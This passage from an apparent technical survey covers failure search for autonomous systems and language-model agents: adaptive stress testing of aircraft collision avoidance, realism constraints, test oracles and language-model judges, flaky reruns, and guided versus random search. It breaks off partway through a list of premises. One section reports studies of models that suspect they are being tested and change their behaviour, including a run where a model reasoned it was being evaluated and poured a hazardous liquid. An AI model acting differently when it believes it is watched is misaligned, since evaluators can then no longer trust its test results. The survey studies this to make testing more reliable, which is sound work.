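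Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. In each iteration, the program follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance, completes the run at random and updates its reward estimate for every choice on that branch. A choice's score is its estimated total reward plus a bonus, c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to that point in the run, n is the number of times the program has made that choice, and c controls exploration. With their setting of c = 100, after 100 visits a choice tried 4 times gets a bonus of about 107, and one tried 25 times gets about 43.

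The collision-avoidance system was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search couldn't save a situation and return to it. Instead, the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so replaying a sequence of seeds recreates the situation exactly. Seeds drawn uniformly at random produce disturbances as often as the probability model specifies, so the random part of the search resembles normal flying. Replay is harder with a language-model agent because its replies can vary even when its environment is identical.

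### Aircraft, flight plans and ships

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018 a standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to an older system, TCAS. Their simulator counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and the pilots' normal manoeuvres came from a statistical model learned from radar data covering United States airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three.

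The search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The 18% isn't an accident rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the aircraft.

Lee and colleagues judged some of the two-aircraft failures to be even rarer than their model predicted. In several, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction during the five-second delay before complying. During the delay, the model let pilots carry on with whatever they had intended, so the search could pick an intention opposite to the instruction. In others, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated toward the other aircraft. Their reason was that ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it instructs them to manoeuvre, and the simulator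 left out the effect of these warnings.

One failure involving three aircraft was more useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were given the same instruction, so following it didn't separate them. The developers already knew about the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

A second version of the method runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The reward rises when the system under test fails and falls when the baseline does, and it still includes the likelihood of both runs. The baseline acts much like a reference solver in a regret calculation, because its success shows that the encounter was survivable.

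Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, and did the same for the reverse, keeping the 10 best runs from each position. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. The 28 came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so the samples are small and many of the cases are related, though other studies also found ACAS X safer. The individual cases are more informative than the totals because they show that ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A developer could compare two versions of a refund agent in the same way to find requests that only the new version gets wrong.

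*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. The search chose waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a failure was a turn whose length did not match its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs each, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method found 24, random sampling found 5, and sampling from a database of real routes found none. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits its sampling to the most promising cases.

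Many of the 4,394 failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which the probability model allowed but made unlikely. The model drew each distance between waypoints from a bell curve based on typical distances set by an expert, and a bell curve can produce distances close to zero. The database, by contrast, can miss realistic failures because it leaves out routes that a pilot might enter by mistake. Developers were also already testing against its routes, so a failure there would probably have come to light earlier.

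Moss and colleagues also changed the reward so that the search no longer looks only for the most likely failure. They subtract the miss distance from the log-likelihood and multiply the result by 100 if the run fails. The miss distance is negative in a failure and more negative in a worse one. With a log-likelihood of −200, a mild failure with a miss distance of −50 scores −15,000, a run without a failure and with a miss distance of 400 scores −600, and a severe failure with a miss distance of −900 scores 70,000. The formula as published therefore steers the search toward severe failures and away from mild ones that may be just as likely.

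The paper reports that the failures were about 13 times as likely as those from random sampling. But the formula it gives divides one logarithm by another, and for probabilities below 1 a larger ratio would mean a less likely failure, so the count of failures is firmer evidence than the likelihood claim.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a collision-avoidance system against several ships controlled by the search. In earlier work, the search set a ship's acceleration at fixed intervals, which could make the ship steer constantly toward its target. They instead let the search choose a new waypoint only when a ship reaches its current one. Each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course. They report that the trained search policy worked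 across different encounters and against a replacement version of the collision-avoidance system. The waypoint rule keeps courses realistic without a detailed probability model, but it also excludes some realistic behavior, such as turning back to pick up someone who has fallen overboard.

### Other ways to keep a search realistic

Most testers of tool-using agents have no equivalent of the radar model, but they can restrict the search in other ways, each with its own errors.

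| Constraint | What it wrongly excludes | What it wrongly admits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and rules written by hand | Cases the author didn't think of, such as 500 orders when the range stops at 100 | Combinations that never occur although each value is in range |
| A model learned from normal data | Events too rare to appear in the data | Combinations that the model treats as independent |
| Sampling from logs | Anything new, such as a tool released last week | Obsolete settings, and attacks that the logs recorded |
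| Replaying documented software changes | Changes that the vendor never announced | Changes to features that the agent's users don't have |
| Ratings by people or models | Real conditions that look absurd | Conditions that sound sensible but never occur |

A tester could easily make the independence error with the refund agent. They might measure from logs that 40% of deployments use pages of 10 and that 0.5% of customers have 100 orders, then multiply the two to get 0.2%. If every shop with such customers had switched to pages of 50, the true figure would be zero. Sampling whole requests from the logs avoids this error because it keeps each request's page size and order count together.

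A tester can replay software changes by, for example, taking a payment service's release notes and applying each listed change to the test version of the tool. The dates in the notes also show roughly how often such changes happen. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates changes instead of replaying documented ones. Its system, ProEvolve, represents an environment as a graph whose points are pieces of data, such as a user's identifier, and whose links include the tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model proposes adding a capability, such as payment by instalments; adding a shortcut, such as one tool that replaces several lookups; or removing a tool. ProEvolve then updates the data, tools and tests together, so that a new feature doesn't refer to records that don't exist.

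ProEvolve turned one online shop and one airline into 220 environment versions with 3,300 tasks. The table shows the share of task steps that three agents completed in the shop.

| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcut added | Tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task after the removal, up from 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Agents with a memory of earlier versions usually made fewer calls but often completed less, since some of their memories were out of date. These differences don't isolate the effect of each change, because ProEvolve generates new tasks for every version and the tasks may differ in difficulty.

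The evidence that the changes are realistic is weaker than the evidence that they work. Li and colleagues report that 96% of the shop versions had no defects in their tools. A language model rated how plausible each change would be in the real world, and the average was 4.76 out of 5. But a language model had also proposed the changes, and a model is likely to rate ideas like its own as plausible. A rater can also be too strict. Someone unfamiliar with HTTP, the web's main protocol, might reject a misspelled field name as unrealistic, but HTTP has used the misspelled field "Referer" for decades.

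People can also rate conditions, but the usefulness of their ratings depends on what they are asked. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving policy on a simulated motorway. The search chose one of five actions for each of the eight nearest cars, which gives 390,625 combinations per step, and the researchers had no probability model for them. They trained a classifier on human judgements of whether a situation was dangerous, and used its score in place of the likelihood. In one scenario, the median share of moments that broke a formal safety standard rose from 21% to 32%. Because the labels measure danger, the score would not favour a likely manoeuvre over an odd one that is equally dangerous. To make the search favour plausible driving, the tester would have to ask the raters how often they had seen such manoeuvres.

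A plausible condition can also produce an implausible failure if the simulator is crude. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, call these failures spurious. Their method finds a candidate failure in a simulator that takes little compute, then tries to reproduce it in a detailed one. It starts just before the end of the failing run, where little can still vary, and works backward through earlier starting points, adjusting the disturbances at each one. If five starting points in a row yield no failure, it rejects the candidate.

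One test used a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the simplified simulator differed from the detailed one only in rounding its values to one decimal place, the method found a failure after 2,840 steps in the detailed simulator, while a search run entirely in that simulator needed 46,800. The method also used 57,200 steps in the simplified simulator, so it saves computation only if those steps take much less of it. Someone testing a refund agent could similarly search for failures with an imitation order tool, then rerun each one on a test copy of the real tool. A failure that happened only because the imitation tool reported 20 orders and then refused to return the second page would disappear in the rerun.

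### Environments without known probabilities

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance, but nobody has these probabilities for much of a language-model agent's environment. Logs can be used to count how often different page sizes, order counts and timeouts occur, but this doesn't work for a customer's email or the wording of a help page, because the same text hardly ever occurs twice.

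The probability that a language model assigns to a text is a poor measure of how often the situation it describes occurs in real use. If each word has an average probability of 0.2, a 50-word email has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵ and a 100-word email about 10⁻⁷⁰. A search that used these probabilities to judge how likely an email is would favour short emails whatever they were about, although long complaints are common. Rewording an email also changes its probability without changing how often customers are in the situation it describes.

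Some searches for language model failures do not consider how likely a condition is in real use. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to generate questions that a model gets wrong, favoring questions that tend to produce failures and that it has explored little. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) scores altered questions by the tested model's success rate and by how many alterations led to them. Both resemble adaptive stress testing but do not reward ordinary conditions, so the frequency of the failures they find must be estimated separately.

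Rough frequencies are often enough for ranking. If a developer knows only that customers with 100 orders on pages of 10 make up between 0.05% and 1% of requests, they can rank this failure below the one at 1.8%, but they can't tell whether it is more common than the one at 0.3%. Errors in the estimates matter more in long runs because they multiply. If a tester overestimates the probability of each of 12 disturbances in a run by a factor of two, the estimate for the whole run is 4,096 times too high.

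One compromise is to judge how likely a situation is separately from how natural its wording is. For example, a tester can estimate from logs how often customers ask for a refund on their oldest order, then have a language model write that request in many ways. The tester chooses situations by their likelihood, and a reader or a second model checks only that the wording is natural.

### Agents that notice the test

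A capable model may recognise an implausible scenario as a test and change its behaviour. This can make passes misleading as well as failures, since an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass configurations in which it would otherwise fail.

*SayDo* (2026) measured how often language models controlling simulated robots suspected they were being tested. In runs with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, the models suspected a test 19% of the time when they gave a single reply and 6% when they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these runs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the runs where it didn't. Two other open models were also unsafe less often when they voiced suspicion.

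If suspicion caused the whole difference for DeepSeek, a test with suspicion in 20% of runs would give an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%. With suspicion in every run, the test would understate the rate by 15 points. But the difference is a correlation, and suspicion may not have caused it. Some hazards may be so blatant that they both look staged and are easy to refuse.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* describes a run in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, guessed that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it. A search that rewards failure would keep that run, even though the model might have refused in a real laboratory.

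It is difficult to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. The 2026 paper *I must delete the evidence* tested whether models would help cover up crimes, and in a follow-up asked several of them whether they were in a test or in real use. GPT-5.2 said it was in a test in 7 of 10 attempts and was unsure in the other 3. The transcripts showed that models treated the question itself as a sign of a test, so their answers don't establish what they had assumed when they weren't asked.

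Classifying an agent's unprompted reasoning avoids this problem. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses a language model to label transcripts as showing conviction, uncertainty or no sign of suspicion, and counts a belief that the environment is simulated as suspicion. *Trilemma* (2026), which places agents in a simulated workplace, lists common false positives. An agent may use "test" or "scenario" as part of its job, suspect a colleague of testing it, or call a decision a test of its judgement. None of these means that the agent believes its environment is simulated, so searching its reasoning for words like "test" would wrongly flag some transcripts.

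All these methods miss suspicion that a model doesn't write down. They also don't reliably detect poor realism. *SayDo* found that models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images didn't look like photographs.

These studies concern unsafe, dishonest or criminal behaviour, which an agent can refuse to carry out if it suspects a test. An agent that reads only one page of orders doesn't have that choice, because it doesn't know it has missed anything. Suspicion might still make it check more carefully, and a tester can look for that effect. If the agent's reasoning mentions that all 20 orders have the same date and consecutive numbers, the tester can vary the dates and numbers, keep the page size and order count, and run the configuration again. A change in the failure rate would mean that the artificial data had affected the result.

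## Deciding whether the agent really failed

A plausible configuration is worth reporting only if the agent really failed in it. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a run succeeded or failed, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding this for inputs that nobody has looked at. The author of a hand-written test can record the right answer with it, but a search program may produce 10,000 configurations overnight, and the agent's run in each one has to be judged.

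A reported failure can mislead a tester in three ways. The outcome may be correct, as when the refund agent properly refunds $40 in two payments of $20 but the oracle checks for a single payment. The task may be impossible for any agent, as when the tool never returns the oldest order. Or the failure may not repeat reliably, as when the agent fails once in a configuration where it succeeds 95% of the time, so the settings don't explain the failure.

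Oracles make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a correct run that the oracle reports as a failure, and a missed failure is a failed run that it reports as a success. Papers on judges usually treat success as the "positive" result, so their false positives are missed failures and their false negatives are false alarms.

### Four ways to check an outcome

| Check | What it compares | Typical false alarm | Typical missed failure |
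|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The shop's records after the run with the expected records | The agent reaches another acceptable result | The agent breaks a rule on the way to the right result |
| Hand-written rules | The agent's tool calls with a list of requirements | The agent works in an unusual but valid order | No rule covers the mistake |
| Stored solution | The agent's answer with a known answer, or with tests written for one | The agent finds a different valid answer | The tests cover only part of the answer |
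| Language-model judge | The transcript or final reply with the request | The judge misreads the run or invents a requirement | The reply sounds convincing |

A final-state check is simplest when the search program creates the records itself. For example, if the task is to refund a customer's oldest order, the program can generate 20 orders, record which is the oldest, and later check whether the agent refunded that one.

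*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared hand-written rules with language-model judges on a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent handled 100 requests correctly. The program then created 300 faulty runs with known labels by altering one step in copies of correct runs, for example skipping the eligibility check before a refund.

| Oracle | Faulty runs reported | Correct runs reported |
|---|---|---|
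| Eight hand-written rules | 67% | 0 of 100 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reading only the request and reply | 61% | 33 of 100 |
| Same model, reading every step and told to check each one | 86% | 0 of 100 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check each step | 99% | 100 of 100 |

The last judge catches the largest share of faults, but it also reports almost every run. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Four of the six fault types left the agent's reply unchanged. On those, the judge that read only the reply reported the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct ones, so its apparent successes were false alarms.

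The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. A further rule that required a fixed order of tool calls caught all 50 faults of one missed type without flagging any correct scripted run. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, probably because real agents don't follow the script's order. The step-checking judge almost always missed three of the four promises that the program had invented and added to the replies.

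### Audits of faulty checkers

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 runs where the models disagreed and a sample of 30 where they agreed.

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Runs | Checker rejected an acceptable result | Task was broken |
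|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, and the checker still rejected the answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Checks on database records did best, with no errors in 24 runs, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often these checkers pass a failed run.

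State checks also need to read the state from a reliable place. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which a tool returns a message saying it wrote a record, though it never writes one, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. The same error in the refund case would be accepting the message "refund issued" without checking the payment record.

Stored solutions cause trouble when a task has several valid answers. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review marked 249 as broken.

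OpenAI found four kinds of fault. Some tests demanded implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions left out requirements that hidden tests enforced, and some pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour. These three produce false alarms. In the fourth, the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only tasks the filter had flagged, so any faults it missed would add to the total. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had made in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

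*Veritas* (2026) measured how often tests are weak by damaging correct answers. In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 36 of 106 audited tasks gave the stored solution full marks even with one block of its changes removed. In Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include gene analysis and option pricing, 27 of 82 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One of these checkers scored a list of genes without penalising wrong entries.

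Developers tend to blame the model for errors in their own checkers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its checkers, and the researchers had first attributed 27 of the resulting discrepancies to the model. Finding such errors takes expertise. Reviewers for *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found that 9 of 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra had been wrongly counted as failures, but only after the physicists who wrote the tasks had examined the runs and their output files.

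### How accurate language-model judges are

A judge may be the only option when a tester can't inspect the final state. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that the definitive check may itself be harmful in a live system. For example, nobody should issue a refund just to grade an agent.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by agents operating phone apps. People had labelled each run as a success or failure. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the best result came from a simple method that gave the judge the request, the actions and 48 screenshots spread across the run. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88% of runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges were close to the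 highest accuracy such labels can measure.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that one model mostly erred by rejecting successes and another by accepting failures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report how often judges of web tasks make each kind of mistake. The table shows their results on 140 runs that in-house experts had labelled.

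| Judge | Model | Failed runs passed | Successful runs reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, which writes a list of criteria from the task alone and then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. It almost never passes a failed run. Moving the two older judges to a newer model made them stricter, so they missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms.

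For most uses of a judge, passing a failed run is worse than failing a good one. Quinn and colleagues argue that a wrong pass can put a broken agent into service, while a wrong fail only requires a retry. False alarms matter more in a search for failures, because a developer has to investigate each one. Some of the Universal Verifier's apparent false alarms may have been real failures, however. When a second group of annotators saw its reasoning, they changed about 17% of their judgements on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure.

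A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges had F1 scores of 84% to 90% at detecting when web agents repeated actions pointlessly, but 27% to 34% at detecting unintended side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. F1 combines the share of real cases a judge catches with the share of its reports that are right.

Asking judges to confirm a checker's verdict may add little. In *TeamBench* (2026), three judges labelled 285 runs, and most of their agreement came from seeing the checker's verdict. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.74 when they could see the verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't.

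### False alarms when failures are rare

An oracle with a low error rate can still produce many false reports when real failures are rare. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests, the agent fails in 1% of them, and the oracle catches every failure but also flags 1% of correct runs as failures. It reports 100 real failures and 99 false ones (1% of 9,900), so about half the reports are false.

A 1% false-alarm rate would be good. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a blinded human audit found that the paper's checker wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid results and accepted 2 of 100 invalid ones. At those rates, a checker would report 98 real failures and 198 false alarms in the 10,000 tests. At the Universal Verifier's rates, it would report about 3,270 failures, of which 99 would be real. The 3,270 figure is only illustrative, because the web tasks in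 Rosset and colleagues' data left more room for disagreement than a refund would.

Small tests of an oracle can't rule out a damaging false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 correct runs as failures, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of requests involved faults, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the runs it flagged could be actual failures. In a real search, nearly half of the wrong answers that ToolFuzz reported were false alarms.

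A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. Another oracle with a 1% false-alarm rate would then cut the 99 false reports to about one. But two similar judges are likely to share mistakes, and a checker that wrongly rejects refunds made in two payments will do so every time. It is more useful to confirm a judge's verdict with a different kind of check, such as a payment record or a human reviewer. A review of tests generated by the ProbeAgent system rejected 638 candidates that had already passed execution checks.

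### Could any agent have succeeded?

The methods based on regret need a reference solver to show what is achievable. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use one to decide whether the agent or the environment is responsible for a failure. Their tool, AIProbe, works as follows:

1. It reads a file that lists the environment's adjustable settings and their permitted ranges.
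2. It draws varied settings by Latin hypercube sampling. Within each environment, it draws tasks the same way, each with a start state and a goal state.
3. An independent planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. It has the same actions available as the agent, but doesn't use the agent's policy or its model of the world.
4. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved.
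5. If the planner succeeded and the agent failed, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner shows that the task has no solution, AIProbe blames the environment.

The planner learns what actions do by trying them in the simulator. It estimates how far the current state is from the goal and tries random action sequences of that length. It then repeats this from wherever they lead, backing up when it reaches an unsafe state. If this doesn't reach the goal, AIProbe tries a breadth-first search, which works through action sequences systematically, to confirm that the task is impossible.

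Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 configurations per trial in each domain. In ACAS Xu, the agent must keep clear of another aircraft. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents move to landmarks without colliding. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies between pipes, and in Lava, the agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava. The researchers tested each domain's ordinary agent and versions with deliberate defects. The last column shows the version that lacked part of the information it needed and had a badly specified reward. The figures are averages over 10 trials.

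| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | Undecided | Ordinary agent's failures on solvable tasks | Defective agent's failures on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 | 96 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 13 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 | 2,138 |

The Lava domain shows most clearly why it matters whether a task is solvable. The ordinary agent failed in 6,815 of 10,000 configurations, and none of those 6,815 had a solution. The number of lava squares was sampled from anywhere between zero and the whole grid, so many grids had no safe path. Mehta and colleagues also report that the fuzzer CureFuzz found about 214,000 failures in this domain, but that count doesn't separate solvable configurations from unsolvable ones.

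In ACAS Xu, the defective agent had fewer failures than the ordinary one. Mehta and colleagues found that the defects made the aircraft fly faster, which took it out of danger. The ordinary agent's failure count isn't reliable, because the paper's tables put it at about 54, at 483, and at 263 on solvable tasks plus 25 unsolvable ones.

AIProbe's verdicts depend on how well its planner works. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 configurations, even with 90 minutes for each. These need a separate label, because failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Counting them as unsolvable would blame the environment for 86% of configurations. The planner is also likely to have solved the easier tasks, so the agent's failure rate on those may be a poor guide to its failure rate on the rest. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit, breadth-first search alone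 ran out of time on 8,569 Flappy Bird configurations, compared with 7,711 for AIProbe's planner.

A fifth domain, a two-legged walking robot, produced no verdicts. The agent failed in 7,880 of 10,000 configurations, but the planner needs the same actions to have the same effect every time, and small numerical errors in the physics simulation prevented this. Most language-model agents work with tools and customers whose responses vary, so the planner would have the same problem with them.

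Mehta and colleagues also described the agent and its abilities to GPT-4o and asked it to write 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. These configurations made the ordinary agent fail far more often than sampling did in ACAS Xu (4,890 failures to 483) and Flappy Bird (7,885 to 1,238), and almost equally often in Cooperative Navigation. But they were less varied than the sampled ones in some domains, and in ACAS Xu they covered about one-eightieth as much of the possible situations.

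The comparison counts all failures, including those on unsolvable tasks. In Lava, GPT-4o's configurations caused 8,793 failures, while the sampled ones caused 6,815. Since the ordinary agent failed none of the solvable tasks in the sample, most of GPT-4o's extra failures were probably on unsolvable tasks. Because the comparison doesn't separate these from the agent's own failures, it can't establish that GPT-4o is better at finding faults in an agent.

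For language-model agents, testers usually replace the planner with something simpler. SSCBench requires a recorded sequence of permitted tool calls that would expose the fault in time. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* solves each case by the method given in the agent's instructions and records the resulting accuracy. If that method can't reach the required accuracy, the task is flawed.

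Rosset and colleagues instead use a verifier that gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page it has no password for can get full marks on the first score and fail the second. Developers still need to know about such cases because they can reveal faults in the shop's software, such as a refund tool that has no way to reach the second page.

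### When a better policy counts as proof of a bug

AIProbe counts a failure against the agent only if the task is solvable. Planning research uses a stricter definition. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as a bug if the policy's cost from there is higher than the lowest possible cost. A run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. An unsolvable state is therefore never a bug, because its lowest possible cost is also infinite.

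Suppose each call to the order tool has a cost of 1, and a reference solver finds the oldest order in 2 calls. An agent that gives up has infinite cost and therefore has a bug under either definition. An agent that finds the order in 5 calls passes AIProbe's test but has a bug under the planning definition.

A tester can prove a bug by showing that a better solution than the agent's exists, without finding the best one. The oracle that Eisenhut and colleagues use stores an upper limit on the cost of solving each state it has encountered. Suppose one state can be solved at a cost of at most 5, and a second state costs at least 2 less to solve. The second state can then be solved at a cost of at most 3, so if the agent's solution costs 4, the agent has a bug. The oracle can miss bugs when its limits are too loose, but any bug it reports is real if the simulator and the comparisons between states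 are correct.

The stricter definition depends heavily on what the tester counts as a cost. If only calls counted, an agent that rereads the payment record after issuing a refund would have a bug because it makes an extra call, even though the check is sensible. The definition also assumes deterministic policies, so a tester working with a language model would have to compare average costs.

### Does the failure repeat?

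*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and it still varied at temperature 0, which should make a model's choices least random. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which resets the software to the same state before each run, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

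Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time in each of 1,000 configurations. Running it once in each gives about 50 failures. On a second run, it would fail again in about 2.5 of those 50 configurations, and on a third run, in about 0.1. The 50 failures did happen, and a customer would have received the wrong refund each time, but those 50 configurations are no more likely to make the agent fail than the other 950.

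Suppose 10 of the 1,000 configurations are truly bad and make the agent fail 80% of the time. In the first run, the agent fails on about 8 of them and fails by chance on about 50 others, so only 14% of the failures come from bad configurations. When the configurations that failed are run again, the agent fails a second time on about 6.4 bad ones and 2.5 others, and the share rises to 72%.

The second run also removes 1.6 of the bad configurations. Requiring a failure to repeat every time would be worse for milder faults, since a configuration with a 25% failure rate has only a one-in-four chance of failing its second run. It is better to rerun each reported configuration several times and estimate its failure rate from those reruns alone, because the search selected the configuration for its first failure. If a configuration failed once and then succeeded four times, the fair estimate is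 0 out of 4.

The unchanged configuration needs as many runs as the changed one. If the refund agent fails 30% of the time with a slow tool and 28% with a fast one, the slow tool is probably not the cause. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated each of 432 combinations of settings and tasks five times and found that about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs, not from the settings.

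Repeating runs filters out chance failures but not systematic oracle errors. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects every refund made in two payments will report a failure each time the agent splits a refund.

### How a guided search climbs toward oracle errors

Random testing reports real failures and false alarms in the proportions in which they occur. A guided search changes those proportions because it generates new configurations from the ones the oracle has already reported as failures, including the false alarms.

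Suppose a search starts with 10 real failures and 10 false alarms and makes 10 altered copies of each. The real failures need a particular combination of page size and order count, so only half the copies still fail. The false alarms occur whenever a customer paid with two cards, which most alterations leave unchanged, so 90% of the copies still trigger them. The search now has 50 real failures and 90 false alarms. Copying and altering these in the same way gives 250 real failures and 810 false alarms. The share of false alarms has risen from 50% to 76%, though neither the agent nor the oracle has changed.

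The effect can be stronger with a judge that gives a graded score, since the search can gradually adjust the wording of a customer's email until the judge misreads the agent's reply. Quinn and colleagues relate errors of this kind to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The search also moves away from failures the oracle misses, such as a confident reply about the wrong order that a judge accepts, because those configurations earn no reward.

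The scores that guide a search toward failures can also be wrong. Eisenhut and colleagues steer their fuzzer toward detours, stretches where the policy's path between two states is longer than the estimated distance, but they warn that many apparent detours are errors in the estimate. Guidance still helped in many of their tests. In a task based on unloading Airbus's Beluga cargo planes, 52% of the states collected with guidance were confirmed bugs, compared with 36% without it. In another domain, Floortile, guidance lowered the share from 11% to 5%. Inaccurate guidance does less damage here because a separate oracle decides whether a state is a bug.

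A tester can apply the same separation to language-model agents by keeping one oracle out of the search. If a judge guides the search and a check of the payment records decides which results to report, the judge's errors can't inflate the final count, though the search may waste runs on them. Inspecting a few reports after each round also shows early whether the search is exploiting a fault in the checker.

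*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the checker when several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the checker. This works for the customer who paid with two cards, if several agents all issue the same correct refund and the checker rejects it. It would mislead a tester if all the agents stopped at the first page of orders and so chose the same wrong order.

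## Whether guided search beats random sampling

A guided search is worth using only if it finds more real failures than random testing with the same resources. Researchers have sometimes omitted random testing from their comparisons, and at least once they accidentally put it at a disadvantage. When other researchers repeated two published experiments under fairer conditions, much of the new methods' reported advantage disappeared, although guidance still helped in several settings.

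### Four premises

The case for guidance rests on four premises:

1. Failures lie near one another, so a configuration close to a failing one is more likely than average to fail.
2. The signal that steers the search, such as a low reward, leads toward failures.
3. Guidance costs little compared with running the agent.
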